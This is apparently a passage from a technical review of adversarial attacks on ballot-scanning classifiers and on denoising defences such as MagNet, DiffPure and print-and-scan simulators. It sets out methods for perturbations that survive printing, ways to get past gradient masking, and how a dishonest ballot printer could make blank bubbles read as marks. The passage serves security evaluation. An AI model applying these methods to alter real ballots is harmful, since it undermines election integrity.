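Each t is one possible version of the print-and-scan chain, such as a small shift with some blur and darkening, and T is the distribution of these versions. The software cannot compute the average over T exactly, so at each step it draws several random versions, computes the gradient through each, and averages the results. The original method instead targets a particular wrong class and limits the expected difference between the clean and altered images after both are transformed.

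The two-pixel classifier shows why the average matters. Suppose there is no denoiser, but the scan swaps the two pixels half the time, as a crude stand-in for misalignment. The perturbation (ε, −ε) raises the score by 4ε on half the scans and lowers it by 4ε on the rest. The average of the two gradients is again (1, 1), so an attacker who follows it darkens both pixels and raises the score by 2ε on every scan. At ε = 0.06, the first perturbation succeeds on half the scans and the second on all of them.

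Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 photographs with the Inception v3 classifier. They gave each photograph a random wrong class as its target and applied 1,000 random combinations of scaling, rotation, shifting, brightness changes and noise. On average, the classifier assigned the adversarial photographs to the target class 96.4 per cent of the time. It classified the original photographs correctly 70.0 per cent of the time under the same distortions, so the distortions alone do not explain the result.

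They also 3D-printed two objects and photographed each 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier identified a turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and as some other wrong object in 16. It identified a baseball as an espresso in 59 and as another wrong object in 31. The team had to approximate lighting, camera noise and colour errors in the printing. The results show that a model of these effects can be useful without being exact, although two objects are a small sample.

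An adversarial perturbation generally has to be larger to survive a wider range of distortions. Ballot scanning may therefore be easier for an attacker to account for than handheld photography, because the scanner holds the page flat and registration removes most of the shift and rotation. The remaining distortions are mainly the printer's dot patterns, blur and tone changes, which simple geometric transformations do not reproduce well.

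### Learned simulators of the printer and scanner

Researchers can train a network to imitate the printer and scanner, then compute gradients through the imitation. In 2019, Jan and colleagues did this with a conditional generative adversarial network, which learns to turn one kind of image into another. According to Purnekar and colleagues, the network modelled printing and photographing before the method applied its other random distortions. They consider the method promising but object that it required hundreds of printed and photographed samples.

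Purnekar and colleagues trained two simulators on patches from 100 face images printed on one colour laser printer. Each simulator contains a U-Net that turns a digital image into an imitation scan. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell imitations from real scans, which pushes the U-Net to produce more realistic imitations.

- **Pix2Pix** trains on aligned pairs. Its loss also includes the average absolute difference between each imitation and the real scan of the same patch. The team aligned 4,678 pairs and discarded patches that they could not align well.
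- **CycleGAN** does not need aligned pairs. It trains a second U-Net to convert scans back into digital images, and penalizes any difference between an original and the version that has gone through both networks. This simulator used 4,914 patches.

The team added random noise to the inputs so that imitations of the same image would vary slightly, as real prints do. The imitations' structural similarity to real scans, where 1 means identical, was 0.84 for Pix2Pix and 0.87 for CycleGAN.

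The first attacks targeted the classifier that identifies which printer produced a page. The test covered 20 documents, each classified by a majority vote over ten patches. The table compares two iterative attacks, I-FGSM and C&W, in three versions. The typical change per pixel is calculated from the signal-to-noise ratios reported for the images before reprinting.

| Attack | Budget (full range = 1) | Typical change, in grey levels | Patches misclassified after printing | Documents misclassified after printing |
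|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 0.03 | 4 | 27.2% | 2 of 20 |
| With ordinary random distortions | 0.15 | 25 | 75.3% | 5 of 20 |
| With distortions and simulators | 0.40 | 56 | 85.8% | 14 of 20 |
| C&W | 0.10 | 5 | 22.8% | 2 of 20 |
| With ordinary random distortions | 0.15 | 27 | 64.9% | 4 of 20 |
| With distortions and simulators | 0.40 | 63 | 79.9% | 13 of 20 |

The gain from 5 to 14 documents is large, but it cannot all be credited to the simulators, because the team also raised the budget from 0.15 to 0.40 when it added them, and the typical change more than doubled. An attack with ordinary distortions at a budget of 0.40 would show how much of the improvement came from the larger budget. The changes were also far more visible than the ballot studies allow, with a typical change of 56 grey levels compared with an l-infinity limit of 16.

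The same problem affects a second experiment, on software that locates licence plates. The team changed only the plate area, printed the whole picture and photographed it with a phone. The attack worked digitally on 19 of 20 images, with or without a simulator. After printing and photographing, the detector missed the plate in 11 of those 19 images without the simulator and 14 with it. But the version with the simulator also allowed larger pixel changes, up to 48/255 instead of 16/255, and a difference of three images could easily be chance. The result without the simulator may be more relevant to ballots, because more than half the attacks survived at 16/255 when the optimisation included only ordinary random distortions. However, a colour picture of a licence plate has far more pixels and detail than a ballot bubble.

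A simulator can also give misleading results. The optimisation may find a pattern that survives the simulator but not the real printer. In the printer-identification test, I-FGSM with simulators fooled the classifier on every digital patch, but on only 69 per cent of the decisive patches after real printing. An attack that fails in simulation may also work in print, because the simulator may destroy a pattern that real printing would preserve. An evaluation therefore needs printed images, preferably from machines that did not supply the simulator's training data. Purnekar and colleagues used the same printer model for training and testing, so they did not measure how well a simulator carries over to a different printer model.

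Collecting printed samples would be a minor obstacle for a ballot evaluation, because hundreds of bubbles fit on a few sheets. Any team that has trained a denoiser already has aligned pairs of digital and scanned images. It can train a simulator on the same pairs, with the digital image as input and the scan as target.

### Optimising with real measurements

An evaluator can avoid simulation errors by measuring each change on the physical object. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) did this with a projector and a camera in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*. Their system projects a pattern onto an object, photographs the scene, updates the pattern according to the detector's response, and repeats. The photographs include the effects of lighting, surface colour and camera noise, so the evaluator doesn't have to model them.

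The team first showed how much printing weakened digitally computed patterns. They tested two object detectors on five objects, including a car, a stop sign and a cup. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without an attack and 0.66 when the team pasted the pattern into the digital image. When the team printed the pattern as a sticker, confidence rose to 0.90, even though the printer was an industrial model costing about $35,000. On average, more than 99 per cent of pixels differed between the digital and printed patterns. Even two photographs of an unchanged scene, taken 30 seconds apart, differed in 78 per cent of pixels.

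In one demonstration, the detector still detected a cup with full confidence despite a printed sticker, but a pattern optimised with the projector made it miss the cup. Biton and colleagues report that, under specific conditions, the method avoids the loss of effectiveness between digital and physical attacks. The method works better on light surfaces, depends on the camera's position and the projector's strength, and produces larger changes than digital optimisation. Unlike an attack on a ballot, it does not have to be imperceptible.

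A projector can display a new pattern immediately, but a comparable ballot test would need a new print and scan for every round, so physical optimisation is slow but still possible. Evaluators may find it most useful for checking whether a digital attack failed because the system is robust or because the simulated printer was inaccurate.

### Gradient masking in the ballot models

An attack that includes every step can still fail if the gradient is wrong, a problem called gradient masking. Mahmood and colleagues found it in ballot classifiers that had no defence. They believe this was the first such case, since earlier examples involved defences.

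The cause was the rounding that stalled APGD under the usual loss. The last layer of each network produces two raw scores, called logits, one for "marked" and one for "blank". A function called softmax converts these into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / ( exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) )

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the logits is p − y, where y is (1, 0) if the correct answer is "marked". For one marked test image, ResNet-20 produced logits of 49.218 and −48.582. The probability of "blank" should then be:

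exp(−48.582 − 49.218) = exp(−97.8) ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³

The smallest number that the standard 32-bit format stores at full precision is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. The computation therefore rounded the probability of "blank" to 0 and the probability of "marked" to 1. The gradient became (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0), which made the gradients in every earlier layer zero too. The attack could not use them to decide how to change any pixel, even though a small change might have worked.

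A similar-looking image had logits of 18.516 and −18.059, which gave "blank" a probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶. That nonzero probability can be enough for an l-infinity attack, because each step depends only on the sign of the gradient at each pixel.

How often the gradient was zero depended on the classifier and its training. When ResNet-20 had trained only on blank and filled bubbles, the first gradient was zero for all 500 filled and all 500 blank test bubbles. When it had also trained on borderline marks, the first gradient was zero for 23 of the filled bubbles and 156 of the blank ones. The linear classifier's gradient was never zero on bubbles. Starting from a random point did not reliably solve the problem, because zero gradients could also occur after the first step. The team did not test 64-bit numbers, which could store the probability in the example.

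The loss that both teams used instead does not have this problem:

L′ = z(wrong) − z(correct)

The loss's gradient is 1 with respect to the wrong class's logit and −1 with respect to the correct class's, however far apart the logits are. In the example, the loss starts at −97.8, and the attack tries to raise it above zero. Mahmood and colleagues adapted it from the difference of logits ratio loss, which also divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. They dropped the division because a ballot classifier has only two classes.

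The change made a big difference at the largest budget, which lets the attacker set every pixel to any value. The table shows the percentage of digital bubbles that each classifier still got right.

| Classifier | Usual loss | Changed loss |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN | 50.0 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 45.3 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | 64.4 | 0 |
| SVM, CaiT and Twins | 0 | 0 |

Adding a denoiser before the classifier would not remove this problem. The gradient is computed from the last layer backwards, so it would be zero before it reached the denoiser. An evaluator who attacked the combined system with the usual loss could mistake the zero gradient for a successful defence. The denoiser may also have flat regions, since its ReLU functions return zero for every negative value. An adaptive test should therefore record how often the gradient is zero at the input.

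### The unlimited-budget check

Mahmood and colleagues recognised gradient masking partly by checking whether robust accuracy fell to zero when the attacker could change every pixel by any amount. It should, because such an attacker can replace a blank bubble with a filled one and vice versa. If accuracy stays above zero, the attack has failed to find changes that exist.

Kamal and colleagues used this check to tune their digital attacks. With the usual loss, CaiT still classified 1.7 per cent of bubbles correctly under an unlimited l-infinity attack, so they switched to the changed loss. They then adjusted the number of steps, the step size or the starting point until accuracy reached zero, and used the same settings for attacks with smaller budgets.

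The next table gives the percentage classified correctly after printing, scanning and denoising. These results differ from those in digital form, where every figure in the table was zero. The table covers the largest budgets and leaves out the two attacks that place extra restrictions on individual pixels. These budgets are all effectively unlimited. For example, changing all 2,000 pixels from white to black has an l2 size of √2,000, or about 44.7, which is within the limit of 45.

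| Attack | SVM | VGG-16 | ResNet-20 | CaiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 255/255 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| l1, 2,000 | 0.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| l2, 45 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 19.8 |
| l0, 2,000 pixels | 0.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

A fully adapted attack should bring all these figures close to zero, even without using a gradient. If the attacker swapped the pictures of blank and filled bubbles, the classifiers should get no more than about 3 per cent right, because they are at least 97 per cent accurate on clean denoised scans. The score of 50 per cent shows that the attacks were not adapted to the print-and-scan chain and the denoiser.

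But, as at smaller budgets, 50 per cent may mean that the classifiers misread every blank bubble and no filled one, which would be complete success for a dishonest ballot printer. The 2025 results support this, since all six classifiers misread every printed blank bubble at the largest budget. If so, the attacks failed only to make filled bubbles look blank, perhaps because their strong, noisy patterns still looked like ink after printing.

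An attack with an unlimited budget also succeeds easily on blank bubbles, because any pattern with enough ink may look like a mark. The check can expose a weak attack, but passing it on blank bubbles gives little assurance that the attack is close to optimal at a budget of 16 grey levels.

Robust accuracy should also never rise when the attacker's budget grows, because the attacker can still use a smaller perturbation. In the 2025 study, ResNet-20's accuracy on printed blank bubbles rose from 96.2 per cent at 16/255 to 99.6 per cent at 32/255. Mahmood and colleagues call this unexpected and note that their attacks did not account for print-and-scan noise. The 16/255 patterns were also allowed at 32/255, so 96.2 per cent is the better estimate of the upper limit on robust accuracy at both budgets.

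An adaptive test would add little for CaiT under the l1 and l2 attacks, which already defeat it on blank bubbles. It would be much more useful for VGG-16, ResNet-20 and SimpleCNN, which resisted the printed l-infinity attacks. SimpleCNN classified every blank bubble correctly after printing and denoising even at 64/255, four times the budget that completely defeated it in digital form. It may tolerate stray ink unusually well, or the attack's patterns may not survive printing and denoising. The published results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

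## What happened to earlier defences that clean the input

Researchers have put cleaning networks in front of classifiers since at least 2014, and several early results were as good as the best ballot results. Most of these defences failed once someone computed the attack through both the cleaner and the classifier. In all the experiments below, the attacker gave the altered file directly to the system, without printing or scanning it.

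Many of the first tests used oblivious attacks, in which the attacker doesn't know the cleaner exists. The printed attacks in both ballot studies were oblivious too.

### Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder

In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) placed an autoencoder before four small networks that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The autoencoder compressed each digit's 784 pixel values to 128 numbers and expanded them again. They trained it on adversarial digits paired with their originals and, like Mahmood and colleagues a decade later, on clean digits paired with themselves.

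Without the autoencoder, the attacks caused errors on at least 99.6 per cent of the digits. An autoencoder trained on attacks against the same classifier cut the error rate to between 2.2 and 2.7 per cent, not far above the rate on clean digits. One trained on attacks against a different classifier kept the error rate to 9.2 per cent or less.

Gu and Rigazio then treated the autoencoder and classifier as a single network and attacked that. The attacks succeeded again, and the average change needed to fool a classifier was 41 to 60 per cent smaller with the autoencoder than without it, so the defence helped an attacker who knew about it. Gu and Rigazio suggest that the autoencoder had weak spots of its own because it had learned to rebuild pixels without using any information about the classifier's task.

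They also trained an autoencoder on random noise alone, without adversarial examples, which makes it more like the ballot denoiser. It still reduced errors under the oblivious attacks to between 5 and 12 per cent, but it too became a liability when they attacked the combined network. Even a simple blur with a 5-pixel filter, which needs no training, reduced errors from nearly 100 per cent to between 44 and 68 per cent, so some resistance to oblivious attacks is easy to achieve.

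### Liao's U-Net and the loss on the classifier's features

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) developed the best-known denoiser of this type in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, published at the CVPR conference in 2018. They used it to protect the Inception v3 classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of colour photographs in 1,000 classes. For the training set, they altered each of 30,000 photographs with seven attacks, producing 210,000 adversarial images with budgets from 1/255 to 16/255.

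Their first two denoisers minimised pixel error. One, a convolutional autoencoder, blurred photographs so much that accuracy on clean images fell from 76.7 to 58.3 per cent. The other, a U-Net, estimated the adversarial noise and subtracted it from the input, which is easier than reconstructing the whole photograph, and its skip connections preserved fine detail.

The U-Net reduced pixel error much more than the autoencoder did. At a budget of 16/255, the attacked images had an average error of 0.0437, which the autoencoder reduced to 0.0360 and the U-Net to 0.0164. But the classifier got only 13.8 per cent of the U-Net's images right, compared with 36.7 per cent of the autoencoder's and 14.4 per cent with no denoiser.

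To find out why, Liao and colleagues measured the disturbance that remained at each layer l of the classifier:

E_l = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

The U-Net removed much of the disturbance from the input image. But the remaining difference between the classifier's values for the denoised image and those for the clean image grew from layer to layer, and by the top layer it was nearly as large as it would have been without denoising. This is called the error amplification effect.

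As with the linear bubble classifier, whatever remains of an attacker's change after cleaning still pushes the output at every pixel in the direction the attacker intended, while the effects of random noise mostly cancel out. A pixel loss does not distinguish between these two kinds of error.

So the team changed the loss. Instead of comparing the denoised image with the original pixel by pixel, they ran both through the fixed classifier and compared its internal values:

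L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

One version used the features at the top convolutional layer. Another, which became the default, used the logits (the raw class scores). The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last column covers attacks computed on a different network, Inception v4.

| Defence | Clean | Oblivious attack, 4/255 | Oblivious attack, 16/255 | Attack from another network, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
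| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 41.0 |
| Autoencoder, pixel loss | 58.3 | 51.4 | 36.7 | 48.8 |
| U-Net, pixel loss | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 55.7 |
| U-Net, logit loss | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 72.2 |

With the new loss, the denoiser almost cancelled the weaker attacks, while accuracy on clean images fell by half a point. Yet its outputs contained more pixel noise than the adversarial images it received. It removed some of the attack but also added a pattern of its own that steered the classifier back to the right answer.

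The denoiser also worked with models and classes it had not been trained on. One trained with Inception v3 protected a ResNet almost as well as one trained for the ResNet itself, and one trained on 750 classes worked on the other 250. An entry based on the feature version won first place among 107 teams in a 2017 competition organised by Google Brain. The organisers ran the same 156 attacks against every entry, so the contest did not test the denoiser against an attack designed specifically for it.

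Liao and colleagues describe two of their attacks as white-box, but concede in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the correct term, because the attacks used the classifier's weights and not the denoiser's.

In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran a standard iterative attack through the denoiser and classifier together. The attack needed no modification because the denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network. At 4/255, where the logit version had scored 75.2 per cent, accuracy fell to 0. They could also make the system report any class they chose 100 per cent of the time.

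They objected to the original test, arguing that "security against oblivious attacks is not useful" because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be present. In earlier work, they had defined the oblivious attacker only to show that some defences failed even against an extremely weak opponent.

### MagNet and the secret autoencoder

One possible response is to let attackers know that a cleaner exists but keep its weights secret, which is called the grey-box setting. Meng and Chen (2017) designed *MagNet* for this setting. A detector rejects images that look very unlike the training data, and an autoencoder, the "reformer", moves the rest towards ordinary images. Both are trained only on normal examples.

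MagNet classified more than 99 per cent of adversarial digits correctly under nine of ten attacks when the attacker was unaware of the defence. Meng and Chen, who designed MagNet, reported that a white-box attack on its reformer reduced accuracy to 0. To make the weights harder to guess, they trained several autoencoders and used one chosen at random, which raised accuracy to 80 per cent in the grey-box setting.

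Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, defeated MagNet without knowing its secret weights. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for changes that fooled all of them at once. Those changes also fooled the defender's autoencoders in 99 per cent of cases on digits and 100 per cent on CIFAR-10 photographs. MagNet raised the average l2 size of the changes from 1.64 to 2.25 on digits and from 0.30 to 0.45 on photographs, but they were still small.

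They also broke APE-GAN, a similar cleaner trained on adversarial examples, and examined why it failed. The adversarial digits differed from the originals by 4.3 on average, and the "cleaned" digits by 5.8. The attack had used the cleaner to turn faint lines into stronger ones.

MagNet also had a weakness that attackers could exploit without knowing about the defence. According to *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018), earlier tests had found it less effective against oblivious attacks that limit the l1 size of the change than against l2 attacks. VGG-16 had a similar weakness in the 2026 ballot study.

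### When the cleaner has no useful gradient

Liao's denoiser was easy to attack because software could compute its gradients. Some other defences clean the image with steps that software cannot differentiate, such as rounding or JPEG compression, and for a time this seemed to protect against attacks.

If a cleaner rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16, pixels of 229, 230 and 231 all become 224. Because a tiny change to the input has no effect on the output, the gradient is zero, and an attack that relies on the gradient makes no progress. But the classifier can still be attacked, because larger changes survive the rounding. A pixel darkened from 230 to 215 becomes 208 instead of 224.

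Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced a way round this called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attack runs the real cleaner forwards, so the classifier receives the image it would receive in use. When computing the gradient, the attack pretends that the cleaner g had simply copied its input:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

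In the rounding example, the classifier's gradient at 224 might indicate that a darker pixel would raise the loss. The attack then darkens the input one level at a time. The rounded output stays the same for 14 steps and drops by 16 on the fifteenth. The approximation works because a cleaner is supposed to return something close to its input. For cleaners that also make random choices, the team averaged the gradient over many runs, as in the attacks on a random print-and-scan chain.

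They applied these methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed white-box robustness, and seven of the defences depended on gradients that were missing or misleading. The attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. Three of the seven cleaned or transformed the image in ways that bear on denoising:

| Defence | Images | First result | Re-test |
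|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformations, such as compression or replacing patches with clean ones | ImageNet | Over 60% for the strongest | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards what a generative model finds likely | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which redraws a digit using an image generator. The attack worked on 45 per cent of digits.

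BPDA can itself make a defence look stronger than it is. In the earlier two-pixel example, BPDA would follow the classifier's weights and produce the change that the denoiser cancels. BPDA's assumption that the denoiser simply copies its input is a poor match for a denoiser that changes its input a lot. The assumption is also unnecessary for the ballot denoisers, because software can differentiate them exactly.

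By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included some form of adaptive attack, compared with close to none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all already tested with adaptive attacks, and got past every one without new techniques. The original teams had often reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without working out how to change it for their own.

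Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest attack on the whole system, including any preprocessing, and adding complications only if that fails. They also conclude that nobody can automate the design of these attacks, since no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. Unless a defence comes with a proof of robustness, as certified smoothing does for small changes, a stronger attack may show that it is less robust than earlier tests suggested.

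### Diffusion purification

The strongest cleaners since 2022 have used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the method known as DiffPure. It first adds random noise to the suspect image x_a:

x_noisy = √α · x_a + √(1 − α) · z

The noise z has a typical size of 1, and α sets how much of the image remains. With α = 0.99, for example, the image keeps 99.5 per cent of its contrast and the added noise has a typical size of 0.1, about three times an adversarial change of 8/255. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's pattern so that the model fills in ordinary detail in its place.

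The defence must add enough noise to disrupt the attack, but not so much that it destroys the object in the photograph, because the model may then restore something else. Nie and colleagues proved that adding more noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images harder to tell apart. The proof does not cover whether an attacker can mislead the neural network that removes the noise afterwards.

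Unlike Liao's team, the DiffPure team attempted a full white-box attack. An ordinary gradient calculation has to store every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory, so they used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and needs much less. Under that attack, DiffPure kept 70.64 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, better than the leading classifiers trained on adversarial examples.

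Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether the adjoint method was the best way to attack diffusion-based purification, and whether BPDA was the strongest test, as most earlier purification papers had treated it. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, computed gradients one segment at a time and added a loss that made the intermediate images deviate from their normal path. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reviews this work, describes the early robustness figures as overestimates, and cites one re-test that found an accuracy of 45.83 per cent.

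*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) addresses the memory problem with software that saves only the image after each denoising step. The software then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time and passing the exact gradient to the step before. This roughly doubles the running time but keeps graphics memory almost constant. The table compares attacks on DiffPure with the same type of classifier on CIFAR-10, all at 8/255.

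| Test | How the attack obtained its gradient | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Kang and colleagues | Segment by segment, with an added loss | 46.88% |
| Du and colleagues | BPDA | 86.08% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact, through every step | 42.75% |

The two bottom rows come from the same team and nearly the same 100-step attack. An evaluator using only BPDA would have reported twice the true figure. On 100 ImageNet photographs at 4/255, an attack with exact gradients reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy to 22 per cent, compared with the 40.93 per cent reported in the original paper. An older type of cleaner, based on energy models, had kept 54.90 per cent accuracy under BPDA, but a version with smoother internal functions kept 6.08 per cent under the exact attack.

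The other complication is that DiffPure adds new random noise on each run, so the same adversarial image may fool the classifier once and fail the next time. Du and colleagues classified each image after 50 purifications and used the average. When they re-ran DiffAttack and scored it this way, accuracy was 61.57 per cent instead of the published 46.88. The published figure understated the defence's accuracy because it counted one chance misclassification as a successful attack.

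Other researchers argue that a defence's chance errors should count against it. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, point out that an attacker may be able to submit the same image repeatedly. If each purification has a 10 per cent chance of ending in an error, ten attempts give at least one error about 65 per cent of the time. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found faults in every earlier implementation of the gradient code. Using corrected code and this stricter rule, they measured robustness below 17.19 per cent. They found that taking a majority vote over several purified copies helped only partly.

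Kassis and colleagues explain the failures much as Gu and Rigazio did: the diffusion model is itself a neural network, so an attacker can pass gradients through it to make it produce the wrong image. They also designed smooth, low-frequency changes that affect many neighbouring pixels together, which reduced accuracy to about 0 even with the vote. They limited these changes by perceptual similarity instead of capping the change to each pixel, so the result isn't directly comparable with the figures at 8/255.

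*TARO* (2026) proposes a purifier in response to the low-frequency attack, and reports that it held up substantially better under that attack than a version of DiffPure, which scored 0.0 per cent. The team that built the purifier ran the test, which used 64 images and averaged the results over three trials. Given what happened to the earlier defences, it is too early to treat this one as an exception.

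Keeping the purifier private may not help much either. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, computed attacks through one public diffusion purifier and tested them unchanged on eight others that used filtering, compression or diffusion. With perturbations limited to 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4 per cent of the time on average. All the systems used the same classifier, so the test represents an attacker who knows the classifier but not the purifier. Success depended on which purifier was used to compute the attacks, and attacks computed through weak purifiers worked poorly against strong ones.

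### An autoencoder for object detection, December 2025

New autoencoder defences still appear without an adaptive test. In *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) protected YOLOv5, a program that locates and labels objects in photographs. They added Perlin noise, a smooth procedural texture from computer graphics, to 999 traffic photographs and cleaned them with a single-layer autoencoder trained on unaltered images.

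Mean average precision, which measures how accurately a model identifies and locates objects, fell from 0.289 to 0.164 under the noise and rose to 0.170 after cleaning, so the autoencoder recovered about 5 per cent of the loss. On a looser version of the score, which accepts roughly placed boxes, the recovery was better, from 0.278 to 0.308. On a stricter version, the autoencoder lowered the score slightly, probably because it blurred the edges of objects.

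The defence has not been tested against an adaptive attack. The noise pattern didn't depend on the gradients of the detector or the autoencoder, and Song and colleagues say they did not address attackers who know about the autoencoder. They also cite compression and random resizing as defences that are hard to circumvent, though accuracy with both had fallen to 0 per cent in the 2018 re-tests. The small gain is best read as evidence about repairing a noisy photograph.

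### What cleaning does offer

These defences failed against attackers who planned for the cleaner. Not all attackers do, and a cleaner has practical advantages for a system whose classifier is hard to change.

Cleaning the input doesn't require retraining the classifier. MagNet needs only the classifier's output, and DiffPure uses a diffusion model already trained for another purpose. Liao and colleagues trained their denoiser on 30,000 photographs for under 30 epochs, while the adversarially trained classifier they compared it with had used 1.2 million photographs for about 200 epochs. In principle, a cleaner can also work against more than one kind of attack, whereas a classifier trained on l-infinity attacks may gain little against others.

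Attacks prepared without knowledge of the cleaner often fail by wide margins. An opponent could realistically download a ready-made attack on a popular classifier, and Liao's denoiser would probably have stopped most such attacks.

Cleaning can also increase the computing time an attack needs. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes two attempts to attack diffusion purifiers. In the first, the team tried to imitate the purifier with a U-Net, but abandoned that approach after about 2,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. The second attempt used exact gradients against a weaker purifier with only nine steps, and took two days on two high-end processors. Of the 64 images that were classified correctly before this attack, 9 (14.1 per cent) were still classified correctly afterwards, by a worst-case count.

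How much credit a defence deserves for slowing an attack is disputed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner hold that a defence is not more robust than another just because it takes ten times as long to attack. This is a reasonable way to define robustness, but a defender facing an opponent with limited resources may still value the delay. The delay shrinks as attack methods improve, as happened with the memory-saving attack on DiffPure.

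Diffusion purification also offers some protection. Without changing the classifier, it keeps accuracy at 42.75 per cent under an exact attack, compared with 0 per cent for Liao's denoiser.

### How far the record applies to ballots

Like Gu and Rigazio's noise-trained autoencoder and MagNet's reformer, the ballot denoiser learned from ordinary images, with no adversarial examples. Both earlier defences protected against oblivious attacks, but lost that protection when the attacker included the cleaner in the attack. The narrow middle of the 2025 ballot autoencoder is unlikely to change this. It compresses the image about 8 to 1, and Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder, which compressed digits about 6 to 1, still became easier to fool.

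The high scores of VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on ballots after printing and denoising are what one might expect from simple images and an attacker who ignores the denoiser. In the experiments on small images, an autoencoder trained without adversarial examples removed most of the oblivious attacks on digits. Ballot bubbles, like digits, are plain, grey and similar to one another. On photographs, Liao's pixel-trained U-Net barely helped, even though it was trained on adversarial examples.

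Error amplification may also matter when denoising unattacked scans. The 2026 U-Net helped VGG-16 and ResNet-20 little on such scans. Kamal and colleagues do not specify the training loss, but if they used pixel error, small errors that look harmless in the image could have grown inside those two networks. It would be sensible to try a loss on the classifier's features, though any improvement should not be taken as evidence of security against attacks.

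The figure of 0 per cent does not carry over to printed ballots, because every attacker in this record could set each pixel exactly. A dishonest ballot printer is limited to a few dozen shades, and printing adds some blur, as well as new noise on every sheet. Knowing the denoiser's weights doesn't remove these limits. An adaptive attacker could overcome any protection that came from the denoiser, but would still lose whatever part of the perturbation the printer destroys.

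For counting random failures in ballot scanning, the averaging used by Du and colleagues is fairly clearly a better fit than the worst-of-several rule. A website may let an attacker submit one image ten times, but each ballot normally passes through the scanner once, and the attacker needs many ballots to be misread. The number of votes changed therefore depends on the share of scans misread, averaged over many prints of the same pattern.

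Secrecy protects the 2025 ballot denoiser less than it protected MagNet. MagNet chose among several autoencoders at random, and Carlini and Wagner had to train 32 stand-ins to attack it. The ballot denoiser is one small, fixed network, so an attacker might need far fewer stand-ins.

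## Other ways to handle printed inputs and attacks

A classifier can also learn to classify printed images without a denoiser. That may solve the accuracy problem, but resisting an attacker takes other measures. Some change how the classifier is built or run, and others check the physical paper.

### Training the classifier on printed images

The simplest alternative to a denoiser is to print and scan labelled images and train the classifier on the scans. This requires a label for each image, but not the pixel-by-pixel alignment with the original that a denoiser needs. It also trains directly to reduce classification errors, whereas the 2025 denoiser was trained to minimise pixel error.

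Leaving out the denoiser loses nothing in principle. A denoiser cannot add information about the original image that the scan lacks, and a large enough classifier could learn to do the work of both the denoiser and the classifier. In practice, a denoiser is useful because it works with several classifiers and leaves an existing classifier unchanged.

In *Printing and scanning investigation for image counter forensics*, Joren, Gupta and Raviv (2022) trained classifiers on prints for a much harder task than reading bubbles. The classifier had to tell whether someone had added noise to a photograph, blurred it, smoothed it with a median filter or left it alone, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The team printed the photographs on one Dell and two Xerox printers, scanned them all on the Dell, cut the scans into blocks and trained three networks, including one of their own design.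 The table gives the average accuracy of the three networks in per cent.

| Training images | Originals | Xerox 1 prints | Xerox 2 prints | Dell prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 99.6 | 24.1 | 24.4 | 23.8 |
| Xerox 1 prints | 32.9 | 70.8 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| Prints from all three printers | 26.4 | 67.4 | 60.8 | 67.1 |
| Prints from all three, plus 25% originals | 89.8 | 66.8 | 62.1 | 65.2 |

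Training on one printer raised accuracy on that printer from chance level to 70.8 per cent, but helped much less on the Dell. Adding the other two printers to the training data closed most of that gap. Accuracy on the first Xerox fell slightly, but this could be random variation, since the one-printer test had only 420 blocks.

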